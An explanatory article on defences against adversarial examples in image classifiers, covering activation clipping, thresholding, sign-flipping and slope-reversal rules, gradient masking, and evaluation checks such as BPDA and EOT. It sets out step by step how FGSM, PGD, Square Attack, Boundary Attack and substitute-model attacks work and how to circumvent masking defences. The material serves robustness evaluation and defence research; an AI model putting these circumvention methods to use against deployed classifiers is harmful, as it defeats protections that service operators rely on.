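# Clipping and Sign-Flipping as Defences Against Adversarial Inputs, and the Problem of Gradient Masking

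## What do clipping and sign-flipping rules do, and what attacks are they meant to stop?

Clipping and sign-flipping defences are small rules that a developer adds to a neural network, often after training, to make it harder to fool. For instance, one rule caps the signals that pass between the network's layers, and another reverses part of the output that a user receives. These defences target adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. A rule can stop an attack by eliminating such inputs, or by disrupting the information the attacker uses to find them. In the second case, which researchers call gradient masking, the inputs still exist. Much of the argument over these defences is about which of the two has happened.

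### Classifiers, margins and adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of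 each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

An attacker cares most about the margin, L, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. If a photograph of a cat gets logits of 9 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 5. The network misclassifies the picture when the margin drops below zero, and the decision boundary is the surface where the margin equals zero. If a service returns only probabilities, an attacker can still compute the margin, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

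*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that gets a wrong label, remains a valid image with values between 0 and 1, and lies within a distance ε of the original, called the perturbation budget. Researchers often measure this distance by the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), and a common setting for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers (the ℓ2 norm).

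*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such a small change to simple addition. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, an attacker can shift the total by ε·m·n by moving every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4.8. In a linear model whose margin is such a sum, that nearly eliminates the cat's lead of 5.

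Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack can lower it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a network with an add-on defence that scored 86.10% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and between 49.10% and 62.29% on attacked ones, depending on the attack. To make figures comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench records clean accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as widely accepted. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, and their robust accuracy ranged from 43.21% to 70.69% at ε = 8/255.

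### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute exact gradients. The gradient here is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, which gives how fast the model's error grows as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on it. The attacker runs the picture x through the network, computes the training loss J (a number that grows as the correct class loses probability), works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of J at each pixel value, discards everything except the signs, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

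x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

With a large ε of 0.25, this single step raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time. After every step, the attacker moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. A typical run at ε = 8/255 takes 100 steps of 2/255. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is plausible for the networks they tested, but it assumes that following the gradient raises the loss, and a clipping rule can make that assumption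 false.

Score-based attackers have no parameters. They send pictures to a remote service and read the scores that come back. Some of them rebuild the gradient by trial: they nudge the picture by a small amount μ in a random direction u, take the change in margin divided by μ as the slope along u, and average over many directions. Square Attack does without gradients. In its ℓ∞ form, the attacker

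1. covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colour values shifted up or down by ε at random;
2. picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, a random shift up or down for the whole square;
3. applies the shift, cuts the result back to the budget and to the range 0 to 1, and queries the model;
4. keeps the new picture if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discards it;
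5. goes back to step 2, with smaller squares as the run proceeds, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The whole loop depends on the comparison in step 4. It also needs very few queries. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that a useful score-based attack takes dozens of queries, and that such attacks can halve a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 100 queries at ε = 8/255.

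A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, which gives no sign of progress until it changes, so the attack has to start from a misclassified input and work towards the original picture. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies. The attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again, discarding any step that restores the correct label. These steps follow the decision boundary towards the original, and the attacker adjusts the sideways step so that about half of the attempts remain misclassified. The attack ends when it can get no closer. On CIFAR-10 the resulting changes were slightly smaller than those from the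 three gradient-based attacks in the comparison, but the attack needs thousands of queries by Chen and colleagues' estimate.

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers a real service faces. Brendel and colleagues argued that deployed systems rarely reveal scores, so the label-only attack is the relevant one. Chen and colleagues replied that a useful service has to tell its users how confident it is, so attackers will have the scores and won't need the slower label-only attack. Both can be right about different products, and the usefulness of a defence that changes only the scores depends on which attacker the service faces.

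### Four rules

Here z is an activation after the ordinary ReLU, and L is the margin a service computes between its predicted class and the runner-up.

- Upper cap: return min(z, c).
- Threshold: return 0 if z ≤ k, and z otherwise.
- Flip: return −z if z < k, and z otherwise.
- Slope reversal: return 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L in place of L, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

With c = 6, k = 3 and τ = 6, values chosen for illustration, the rules act as follows.

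| Input (z or L) | Upper cap | Threshold | Flip | Slope reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The cap is the oldest of these in the literature on attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tried a ReLU with a ceiling of 6 as one of several replacements for the standard one. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) then gave a reason for the cap in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. An ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so a small disturbance in the input can build up from layer to layer until it activates the wrong class. A cap limits how far the output can move, and that limit depends on the ceiling and the number of units, whatever the weights. But the limit does not shrink with the disturbance, so a tiny change to the picture may still move the output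 by the full amount. *PAD-FT* (2024) also caps activations, but does so to suppress backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model's training data.

Thresholding removes small values instead of limiting large ones. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) proposed it in *JumpReLU*, reasoning that weak signals carry much of the adversarial disturbance and strong ones carry the content. Their rule replaces every ReLU in a trained network and uses the same threshold k throughout, since varying it by layer did not seem to help.

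The flip is the crudest way to reverse a signal, and no well-known defence appears to use it in exactly this form. The most similar defence is the tent activation, whose response rises and then falls as the signal grows. *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) justifies this shape by noting that if a unit's response only ever rises, an attacker can always find a direction that raises it further.

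Slope reversal is the linear version of Chen and colleagues' defence, for which they set τ = 6. Suppose an attack on the cat has cut the true margin from 5 to 2. The service reports a rise from 1 to 4, so an attacker who follows step 4 of Square Attack discards the improvement. The reported margin still drops sharply where the true one crosses a multiple of τ, as between 7 and 5 in the table. These drops keep the reported score within τ of the true one, so honest users lose little. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) had already used misleading scores against people who copy a model by querying it, mapping several logit values to the same probability.

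Two other operations are also called "clipping" but are not defences. Attackers clip pixel values to the valid range so that the altered picture is still an image, as in step 3 above. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents an attack library that offers this as an option. Developers clip gradients during training to limit the size of each weight update, which keeps training stable. Gradient clipping does not add a rule to the finished model.

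### Inside the network or on its output

The cap, the threshold and the flip are part of the network, so they change the function it computes and move its decision boundary. Some adversarial examples may disappear, new ones may appear, and some clean pictures may get a different label. All three kinds of attacker face the altered model.

Slope reversal does not change any labels, so every adversarial example for the original model also works against the defended one. Fu, Guo and Luo note in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) that a rule of this type has no effect on label-only attacks. A white-box attacker can ignore it and work from the unaltered logits. It can only slow down attackers who depend on the scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not improve worst-case robustness. Some other output rules can change the label when the model is uncertain. For example, *Boundary Defense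 Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds random noise to the scores whenever the top score falls below a threshold.

These rules appeal to defenders mostly because they add little computation, and some leave clean accuracy unchanged. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacked pictures, multiplies the training computation several times and can take more than 10% off accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, according to Chen and colleagues. They also cite a defence that readjusts the model for each query and adds over 700% to the computation at test time. The method of Erichson and colleagues needs no retraining. They choose k on held-out data and accept a moderate loss of clean accuracy, which grows with k. Zantedeschi and colleagues report that the cap adds almost no training computation. Rules that preserve the label cannot change clean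 accuracy, and researchers are still proposing new ones. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) choose the returned probabilities so that the slope an attacker infers points away from the true one.

Chen and colleagues' full method adjusts the logits over 100 rounds of optimisation for each query, to keep the reported confidence accurate while making the margin misleading. They call the added computation negligible, but Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, think it could be a problem when a prediction is needed immediately, as in a self-driving car on a motorway.

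## How can such a rule hide a weakness without removing it?

The term "gradient masking" comes from an attack that used none of its target's gradients. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, considered an attacker who can send inputs to a remote classifier and sees only the label that comes back. The attacker trains a second network, called the substitute, to give the same labels, and computes gradients on that instead. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker

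1. collects a few pictures of each digit and asks the target to label them;
2. trains the substitute on those labels;
3. makes new pictures by moving each old one a short way in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for its label;
4. asks the target to label the new pictures, retrains the substitute, and repeats steps 3 and 4 for several rounds;
5. runs FGSM on the finished substitute and sends the altered pictures to the target.

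The last step relies on transfer. An input that fools one network often fools another trained on the same task, because their decision boundaries lie in similar places. In attacks that used 800 queries, digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered pictures, although the perturbation limit was large, at 0.3.

Papernot and colleagues then tried the attack on models with defences such as defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced. This flattens the output around the training pictures. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but it succeeded when they ran it on a substitute and transferred the results. Distillation had removed the slope without removing the misclassified inputs. Papernot and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for defences that build a model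 without useful gradients.

Their results for adversarial training were mixed. They trained one digit classifier on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Direct FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of pictures, while examples from the substitute succeeded on 38.54%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct gradient must have been misleading. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the two attacks succeeded on only 0.91% and 1.31%, so that classifier had become harder to fool at ε = 0.3, at least with FGSM.

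*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey, concludes from such cases that attackers can use transfer to evade any defence that disrupts their search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong predictions. This is slightly too strong, since some examples fail to transfer. But the attack is hard to prevent because it needs only the model's labels, which a classification service can hardly withhold.

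Later definitions of gradient masking cover more than missing gradients. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small or too noisy, or that point the wrong way. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking by whether the local gradient usefully lines up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. It calls masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, because the two directions can line up well, badly or not at all.

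### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

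- **Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect. They arise when a defence contains a jump or is numerically unstable, or when following the slope does not lead to a higher loss overall. One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, each of which records whether the value exceeds a certain threshold.
- **Stochastic gradients** depend on random choices that the defence makes at test time. Another of the seven dropped activations at random, so a gradient from a single run was a poor guide to the next.
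- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise in very deep computations, for instance when a defence passes an image through a network many times. The gradient is then a product of many slopes, which can shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

Athalye and colleagues also showed how attackers can get around each kind of gradient masking, by replacing the step that breaks the gradient with a smooth approximation (BPDA), averaging over the randomness (EOT), and changing variables to avoid the deep computation.

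The four rules from the previous section, and the random noise that some services add to their scores, fit this scheme as follows.

| Rule | Slope of the rule | Kind of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Upper cap | 0 above the ceiling c | Vanishing, in a loose sense |
| Threshold | 0 below k, with a jump at k | Vanishing in a loose sense below k, shattered at k |
| Flip | −1 below k, with a jump at k | Shattered |
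| Slope reversal | −1, with a jump at each multiple of τ | Shattered |
| Random noise | Changes from query to query | Stochastic |

The cap does not fit neatly into Athalye and colleagues' category of vanishing gradients, because they connect these with depth and a cap can flatten the output of a single layer. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines the category more broadly, as any gradient too small or too large for an attack to use, which includes the cap. However, a cap masks the gradient only when it flattens most of the paths from the input to the output. A zero slope in one unit is not enough. An ordinary ReLU also has a zero slope for negative sums, and attacks on ReLU networks work well because other units still carry the gradient.

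With the flip, the local slope is correct but points the attacker in the wrong direction. If k = 3, raising the signal from 2.8 to 2.9 changes the output from −2.8 to −2.9, so an attacker who wants a higher output will lower the signal, even though raising it to 3 would make the output jump to +3.

A rule can also mask gradients while hardly changing any value in the network. *Gradient Concealment* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a tiny sine wave, ε·sin(wx), with height ε = 10⁻⁸ (here a constant of the defence, not the perturbation budget) and frequency w = 10²⁰. The slope of the wave is ε·w·cos(wx), which can reach 10¹², while the slope of the unaltered signal is 1. The sign of the combined slope is therefore close to random. In tests on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using PGD with a budget of 8/255, the wave raised the share of correctly classified ImageNet pictures that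 stayed correct under attack from 0% to 97.4%. Clean accuracy moved only from 77.9% to 78.6%.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with a real gain in robustness. The wave changes each value by at most a hundred-millionth, so nearly every picture that fooled the original network should fool the new one. All three attacks in the experiment followed gradients, so none of them could show this. The 97.4% measures how badly PGD performs when its gradient is meaningless. Pei and colleagues nevertheless report that the module held second place in one phase of a public robustness competition.

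Masking can arise without such a module, so developers can't assume that gradients are usable just because they didn't intend to mask them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) points out that nobody designed distillation or adversarial training to mask gradients, but that training a model to resist attacks can easily have this effect. Athalye and colleagues cite *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) as a source on models that learn gradients pointing the wrong way. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) argues that label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain answers, also causes masking, outside the three categories. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), one type of classifier based on the Laplace kernel, a standard measure of similarity between inputs, showed masking although nobody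 had added a defensive rule.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The correct class has the score x₁ and the other class has the score x₂, so the margin is L = x₁ − x₂. At the point (0.5, 0.3) the margin is 0.2. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.15.

Without a defence, the margin rises with x₁ and falls with x₂. FGSM therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂, each by the full 0.15, to reach (0.35, 0.45). The margin there is −0.1, so the model gives the wrong answer. The nearest misclassified points are just over 0.1 away, because moving each coordinate by 0.1 in these directions brings the margin to zero.

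Now suppose the service caps the margin, returning min(L, 0.1). It returns 0.1 at the starting point and everywhere close to it, so both slopes are zero there. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM does not move. PGD started from the same point would not move either, however many steps it took. Yet (0.35, 0.45) is still within the budget, and the model still misclassifies it.

The flat region ends where the true margin drops below 0.1. An attacker who starts from a random point within the budget has about a 22% chance of landing beyond that edge, where the gradient works normally. A random start helps less on real pictures, because random changes to 3,072 pixel values largely cancel out. They usually move the margin much less than a coordinated change of the same size.

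If the service instead applies slope reversal, D(L) = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L, with τ = 0.25, the reported margin at the starting point is 0.05 and its slope is −1. An attacker who tries to lower the reported margin with one FGSM step raises x₁ and lowers x₂, reaching (0.65, 0.15), where the true margin has risen to 0.5 and the model's confidence in the right answer has increased.

An attacker who takes smaller steps gets stuck. As the true margin rises from 0.2 towards 0.25, the reported margin falls from 0.05 towards zero, so the attack appears close to succeeding. At 0.25 the reported margin jumps to 0.5, so the attacker steps back and stays just below 0.25.

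The attacker can get around this by reversing the step. To raise the reported margin, the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which leads directly to (0.35, 0.45). The table below gives the margin of the correct class at all three points.

| Point | True margin | Reported with the cap | Reported with slope reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3), the start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (0.35, 0.45), misclassified | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
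| (0.65, 0.15), where the misled attacker arrives | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Something similar happened with a published defence. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, one of Athalye's co-authors, ran a defence from a leading security conference using its developers' code. The classifier had 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Under the developers' attack, its accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient one way made the model more accurate, going the other way should make it less accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the step, and accuracy fell to 5%.

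### Rules that never change the label

In both versions of the example, the misclassified point stayed where it was. This provably holds for every output rule that does not change the predicted label.

Let f(x) and g(x) be the labels that the original and defended models give to an input x, and suppose that g(x) = f(x) for every valid input. Then for any picture x with correct label y, any perturbation budget ε and any distance measure, both models have the same adversarial examples around x, so the nearest one is equally far away.

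An input x′ is an adversarial example for the defended model if it is valid, lies within ε of x, and g(x′) ≠ y. Since g(x′) = f(x′), the last condition is the same as f(x′) ≠ y, and the first two do not depend on the model. The defended and original models therefore have the same adversarial examples. The same reasoning without the limit ε shows that they misclassify the same inputs at every distance, so the smallest distance from x to a misclassified input is also the same.

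Both output rules in the example meet the assumption. The cap never turns a positive margin negative or a negative margin positive, and slope reversal always gives the predicted class a positive lead.

The proof does not depend on gradients or smoothness, so it also covers rules with jumps, and random rules as long as the label never changes. Worst-case accuracy is therefore the same before and after the defence. If a test shows higher robust accuracy with such a rule, the increase comes entirely from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that still exist. Chen and colleagues expect such an increase for their own defence under AutoAttack, and call it undesirable. The substitute attack uses only labels, so it works as before.

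*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier that returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is switched to a mode that returns only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture then has no visible effect on the output, so the attacker has no gradient. But the model still classifies as a cat every picture it classified as a cat before the switch, and the attacker only has fewer clues about where those pictures are.

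### Clipping inside the network

The proof does not apply to a rule inside the network, because capping hidden activations can change labels, which makes f and g differ. Two small networks show that the same cap can either remove adversarial examples or add them.

Call them P and Q. Each has two hidden units, a and b.

- In P, a = x₁/2 and b = x₂, and the margin is 2a − b.
- In Q, a = x₁ and b = x₂/2, and the margin is a − 2b.

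Both networks have the margin x₁ − x₂, so they classify every input the same way and have the same adversarial examples. We now cap every hidden unit at 0.32 and return to the point (0.5, 0.3) with a budget of 0.15.

In P, the attacker can lower x₁ no further than 0.35, so 2a is at least 0.35. The cap limits b to at most 0.32, so the margin is at least 0.03 and P has no adversarial examples left within the budget. The nearest one used to be just over 0.1 away and is now just over 0.18 away.

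In Q, x₁ stays above 0.32 throughout the budget, so the cap fixes a at 0.32 and the margin becomes 0.32 − x₂. The margin at the starting point falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The point (0.5, 0.35), which Q previously classified correctly with a margin of 0.15, now has a margin of −0.03 and is misclassified. The adversarial example nearest the starting point is just over 0.02 away, and an ordinary gradient attack can find it because the slope along x₂ still points towards it.

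The cap that improves P can also make it misclassify clean inputs. The uncapped network assigns (0.4, 0.6) to the other class, with a margin of −0.2. After capping, the margin is 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, and P assigns the input to the first class. If the original label was right, P is more robust on the first class because it misclassifies clean inputs from the other. Only a test on clean inputs from both classes would reveal these errors.

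So we can't tell whether a cap helps from the form of the rule or from the behaviour of the uncapped network. That leaves testing and certification. Testing can prove that adversarial examples exist, but not that they are absent. A certificate proves that no input within the budget changes the label. The proof for P is short, since subtracting at most 0.32 from at least 0.35 always leaves a positive number.

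Masking can also occur here, because a jump or flat stretch inside a network disrupts gradients as effectively as one on its output. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own network, which makes a hard choice on the forward pass but takes gradients from a softer version of that choice, and the two match poorly. The evaluation therefore attacks the model through the smooth version, adds Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and counts the lowest accuracy from any attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* likewise checks for obfuscated gradients before crediting its activation-rescaling module with robustness.

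An estimate based on gradients cannot replace a certificate, as Goodfellow showed for a score called CLEVER. The score uses gradients sampled at random points around a picture to estimate how fast the output can change, and from that how large a perturbation the attacker must need. Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function, h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c, in front of an ordinary vulnerable network, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255, the function rounds each value up to the next multiple of 1/255, which barely changes a digital image. But each step is flat, so practically every sampled gradient is zero, and the network gets a CLEVER score that indicates high robustness. A similar error can occur by accident, when a unit saturates so far that the computer rounds its slope to zero.

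### What is it worth to make an attack more expensive?

Defenders can reasonably reply that the proof is about which adversarial examples exist, while an attacker still has to find one. A real attacker may have no access to gradients, a limited number of queries and no knowledge of which rule the service applies. Chen and colleagues argue that working out the rule takes extra queries and considerable manual effort. If a service blocks accounts after 1,000 queries and a rule raises the number of queries an attack needs from 100 to 10,000, many attackers will fail, even though the model has the same weaknesses as before.

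There is also evidence that academic attacks poorly represent real ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) says that abundant real-world evidence suggests attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot normally query such a system, and the measurements it uses are so closely linked that an attacker can't change one without affecting others. The paper cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

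This evidence is a reason to worry less about white-box attacks, but it gives little support for masking, because a rule that spoils gradients or scores does not affect an intruder who changes inputs without gradients or queries. *A No-Defense Defense* concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks achieve too little in intrusion detection to justify their drawbacks. Masking the output is useful against a narrower group of attackers who can query a service, use its scores to guide their changes, and do not know or guess the rule.

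How long the protection lasts depends on whether the attacker has to do the extra work once or for every attack. An attacker may need many queries and some thought to discover that a slope is reversed, but can then change a sign and attack with about as much effort as if there were no defence. Other attackers can use the same discovery. Randomness adds work to every attack, because the attacker has to average over several runs at each step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten runs per step were enough against the defence that dropped activations at random. Needing ten times as many runs might matter to an attacker who pays for each query, but would make little difference to one who has a copy of the model.

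Athalye and colleagues do not count extra effort for the attacker as robustness. If two defences are equally robust, they write, and one takes ten seconds to attack while the other takes one second, the extra time does not make the first more robust. They also think a convincing defence should at least allow for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much less. The two groups are answering different questions, and their disagreement does harm only when someone presents a result about the effort an attack takes as a result about robustness.

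A defender who has tested a masking rule against realistic attackers can fairly claim that someone with a stated number of queries, a stated perturbation budget and no knowledge of the rule will usually fail to fool the service. That claim is specific enough for others to check, but it no longer holds once the rule becomes known or the attacker switches to using labels or a substitute model. The same tests do not show that the rule reduces the number of adversarial examples or moves them further from the original inputs. The proof shows that a rule that never changes the label does neither. A cap or threshold inside the network may do so, but the failure of an attack that relied on the masked gradient is not evidence that it does.

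## How do evaluations tell hidden gradients from real robustness?

When an attack fails, either the model has no adversarial examples within the budget or the attack has missed them. Evaluators distinguish these cases by running several attacks whose relative strength they already know. If a weaker attack succeeds more often than a stronger one, something is interfering with the stronger attack, and its failure is not evidence that the model is robust.

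### Five results that should not occur

Athalye and colleagues list five results of this sort. Each contradicts something that must hold when attacks work properly.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterated one. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck where every small step makes things worse, like the attacker who stopped just below a margin of 0.25 in the slope-reversal example.
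2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one, as happened with one of Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers. Extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker.
3. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
4. Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget. When ε = 1, every valid picture is within the budget, so the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. An attack that fails even then is not searching properly.
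5. Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows. Every picture within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so a larger budget never takes an option away.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) report a very clear example of the second sign. They trained image classifiers by having them guess labels at random, according to their own probabilities, and rewarding correct guesses. They then attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with 250 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 7, which is as much as moving every colour value by 32/255. The network kept 56% accuracy, against 5% for the same network after ordinary training. But the reward-trained network's accuracy was 8.29% on adversarial pictures made using the ordinary network, compared with 48.84% on pictures made with its own gradients. Its gradients changed direction so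 much from step to step that successive steps of the attack partly cancelled out.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove adversarial examples, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combined version's accuracy was 30.88% on adversarial pictures made with the ordinary network and 22.56% on those made with an adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks without the rewards scored only 9.53% on the pictures from the ordinary network, so some of the gain holds against attacks transferred from another network. However, the combined version scored 46.91% on pictures made with its own gradients, so attacks using those gradients still miss about half of the weakness.

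The third sign is informative only when it appears. In the example with two coordinates, about one random point in 18 within the budget is misclassified, so sampling quickly reveals the capped margin. In a picture, random changes to so many values largely cancel out. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs, a coordinated change of 8/255 shifts the margin by 4.8, but a random one typically shifts it by 0.05. Even the best of 100,000 random points would shift it by only about 0.2. Sampling will therefore usually find nothing on real pictures, whether or not the gradients are masked.

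If the attack starts from the original picture, a cap on the returned margin triggers the second, fourth and fifth signs, because neither FGSM nor PGD changes the picture. The first sign does not appear because both attacks fail equally. With slope reversal, a larger budget can even help the defender, because the misled attacker pushes the picture further into the correct class. A threshold in the hidden units is harder to notice because some units still carry a gradient. It is most likely to show up when an attack that can cross the jumps, such as Square Attack, beats PGD.

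### Checking the gradient against the function

An evaluator can also test the gradient directly, by comparing the slope that the software computes with a finite difference, which is an estimate from the outputs alone. The evaluator moves one pixel value up and down by a small amount h and measures how the loss J changes:

slope ≈ (J(x + h) − J(x − h)) / 2h

A full comparison on a CIFAR-10 picture takes two runs for each of the 3,072 values, or 6,144 in total. Comparing slopes along a few random directions takes fewer runs.

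The differences between the three rules' results are easiest to see on a single value with the earlier settings (c = 6, k = 3 and τ = 6).

- The cap turns an activation of 8 into 6. The computed slope is 0, and a small finite difference is also 0.
- The threshold turns an activation of 2.95 into 0, with a computed slope of 0. With h = 0.1, the finite difference compares 2.85 with 3.05, whose outputs are 0 and 3.05, and gives a slope of 15.25.
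- Slope reversal turns a margin of 2 into 4. The computed slope is −1, and so is a small finite difference.

Only the threshold fails the test, and only near its jump. The other two gradients are correct, but they describe a function that is useless to the attacker. Agreement between the two slopes therefore rules out only an error in the computation.

Wider steps can show that the capped unit does respond, since lowering its activation from 8 to 4 changes the output from 6 to 4. Raising the true margin from 2 to 8 raises the reported margin from 4 to 10, which gives the correct slope of 1. Any step of exactly τ gives this slope, because the reported margin also changes by τ.

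### Replacing the gradient: BPDA and EOT

Once evaluators know which part of a model spoils the gradient, they can replace that part's slope. In BPDA, the attacker

1. runs the picture through the defended model exactly as it is, including the rule;
2. works backwards from the loss as usual until reaching the rule;
3. uses the slope of a smooth function with similar outputs in place of the rule's own slope;
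4. continues back to the pixels and takes an ordinary PGD step;
5. repeats the process, and counts a success only when the real defended model gives the wrong label.

When a defence returns nearly the same values it receives, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose slope is 1. For a cap or slope reversal, this means ignoring the rule during the backward pass. In the two-coordinate example, the slopes at (0.5, 0.3) become 1 and −1 under either rule, and one step reaches the misclassified point (0.35, 0.45). For a threshold, an ordinary ReLU is a natural substitute.

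BPDA should use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues also note that BPDA can improve the gradient of a network that is already differentiable, which matters for a cap because its slope exists almost everywhere but is often zero.

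EOT deals with randomness. If a defence applies a random change t to the picture, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all such changes. For smooth functions, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker

1. runs the same picture through the defence n times, with new random choices each time;
2. computes the gradient of each run;
3. averages the n gradients and takes one step.

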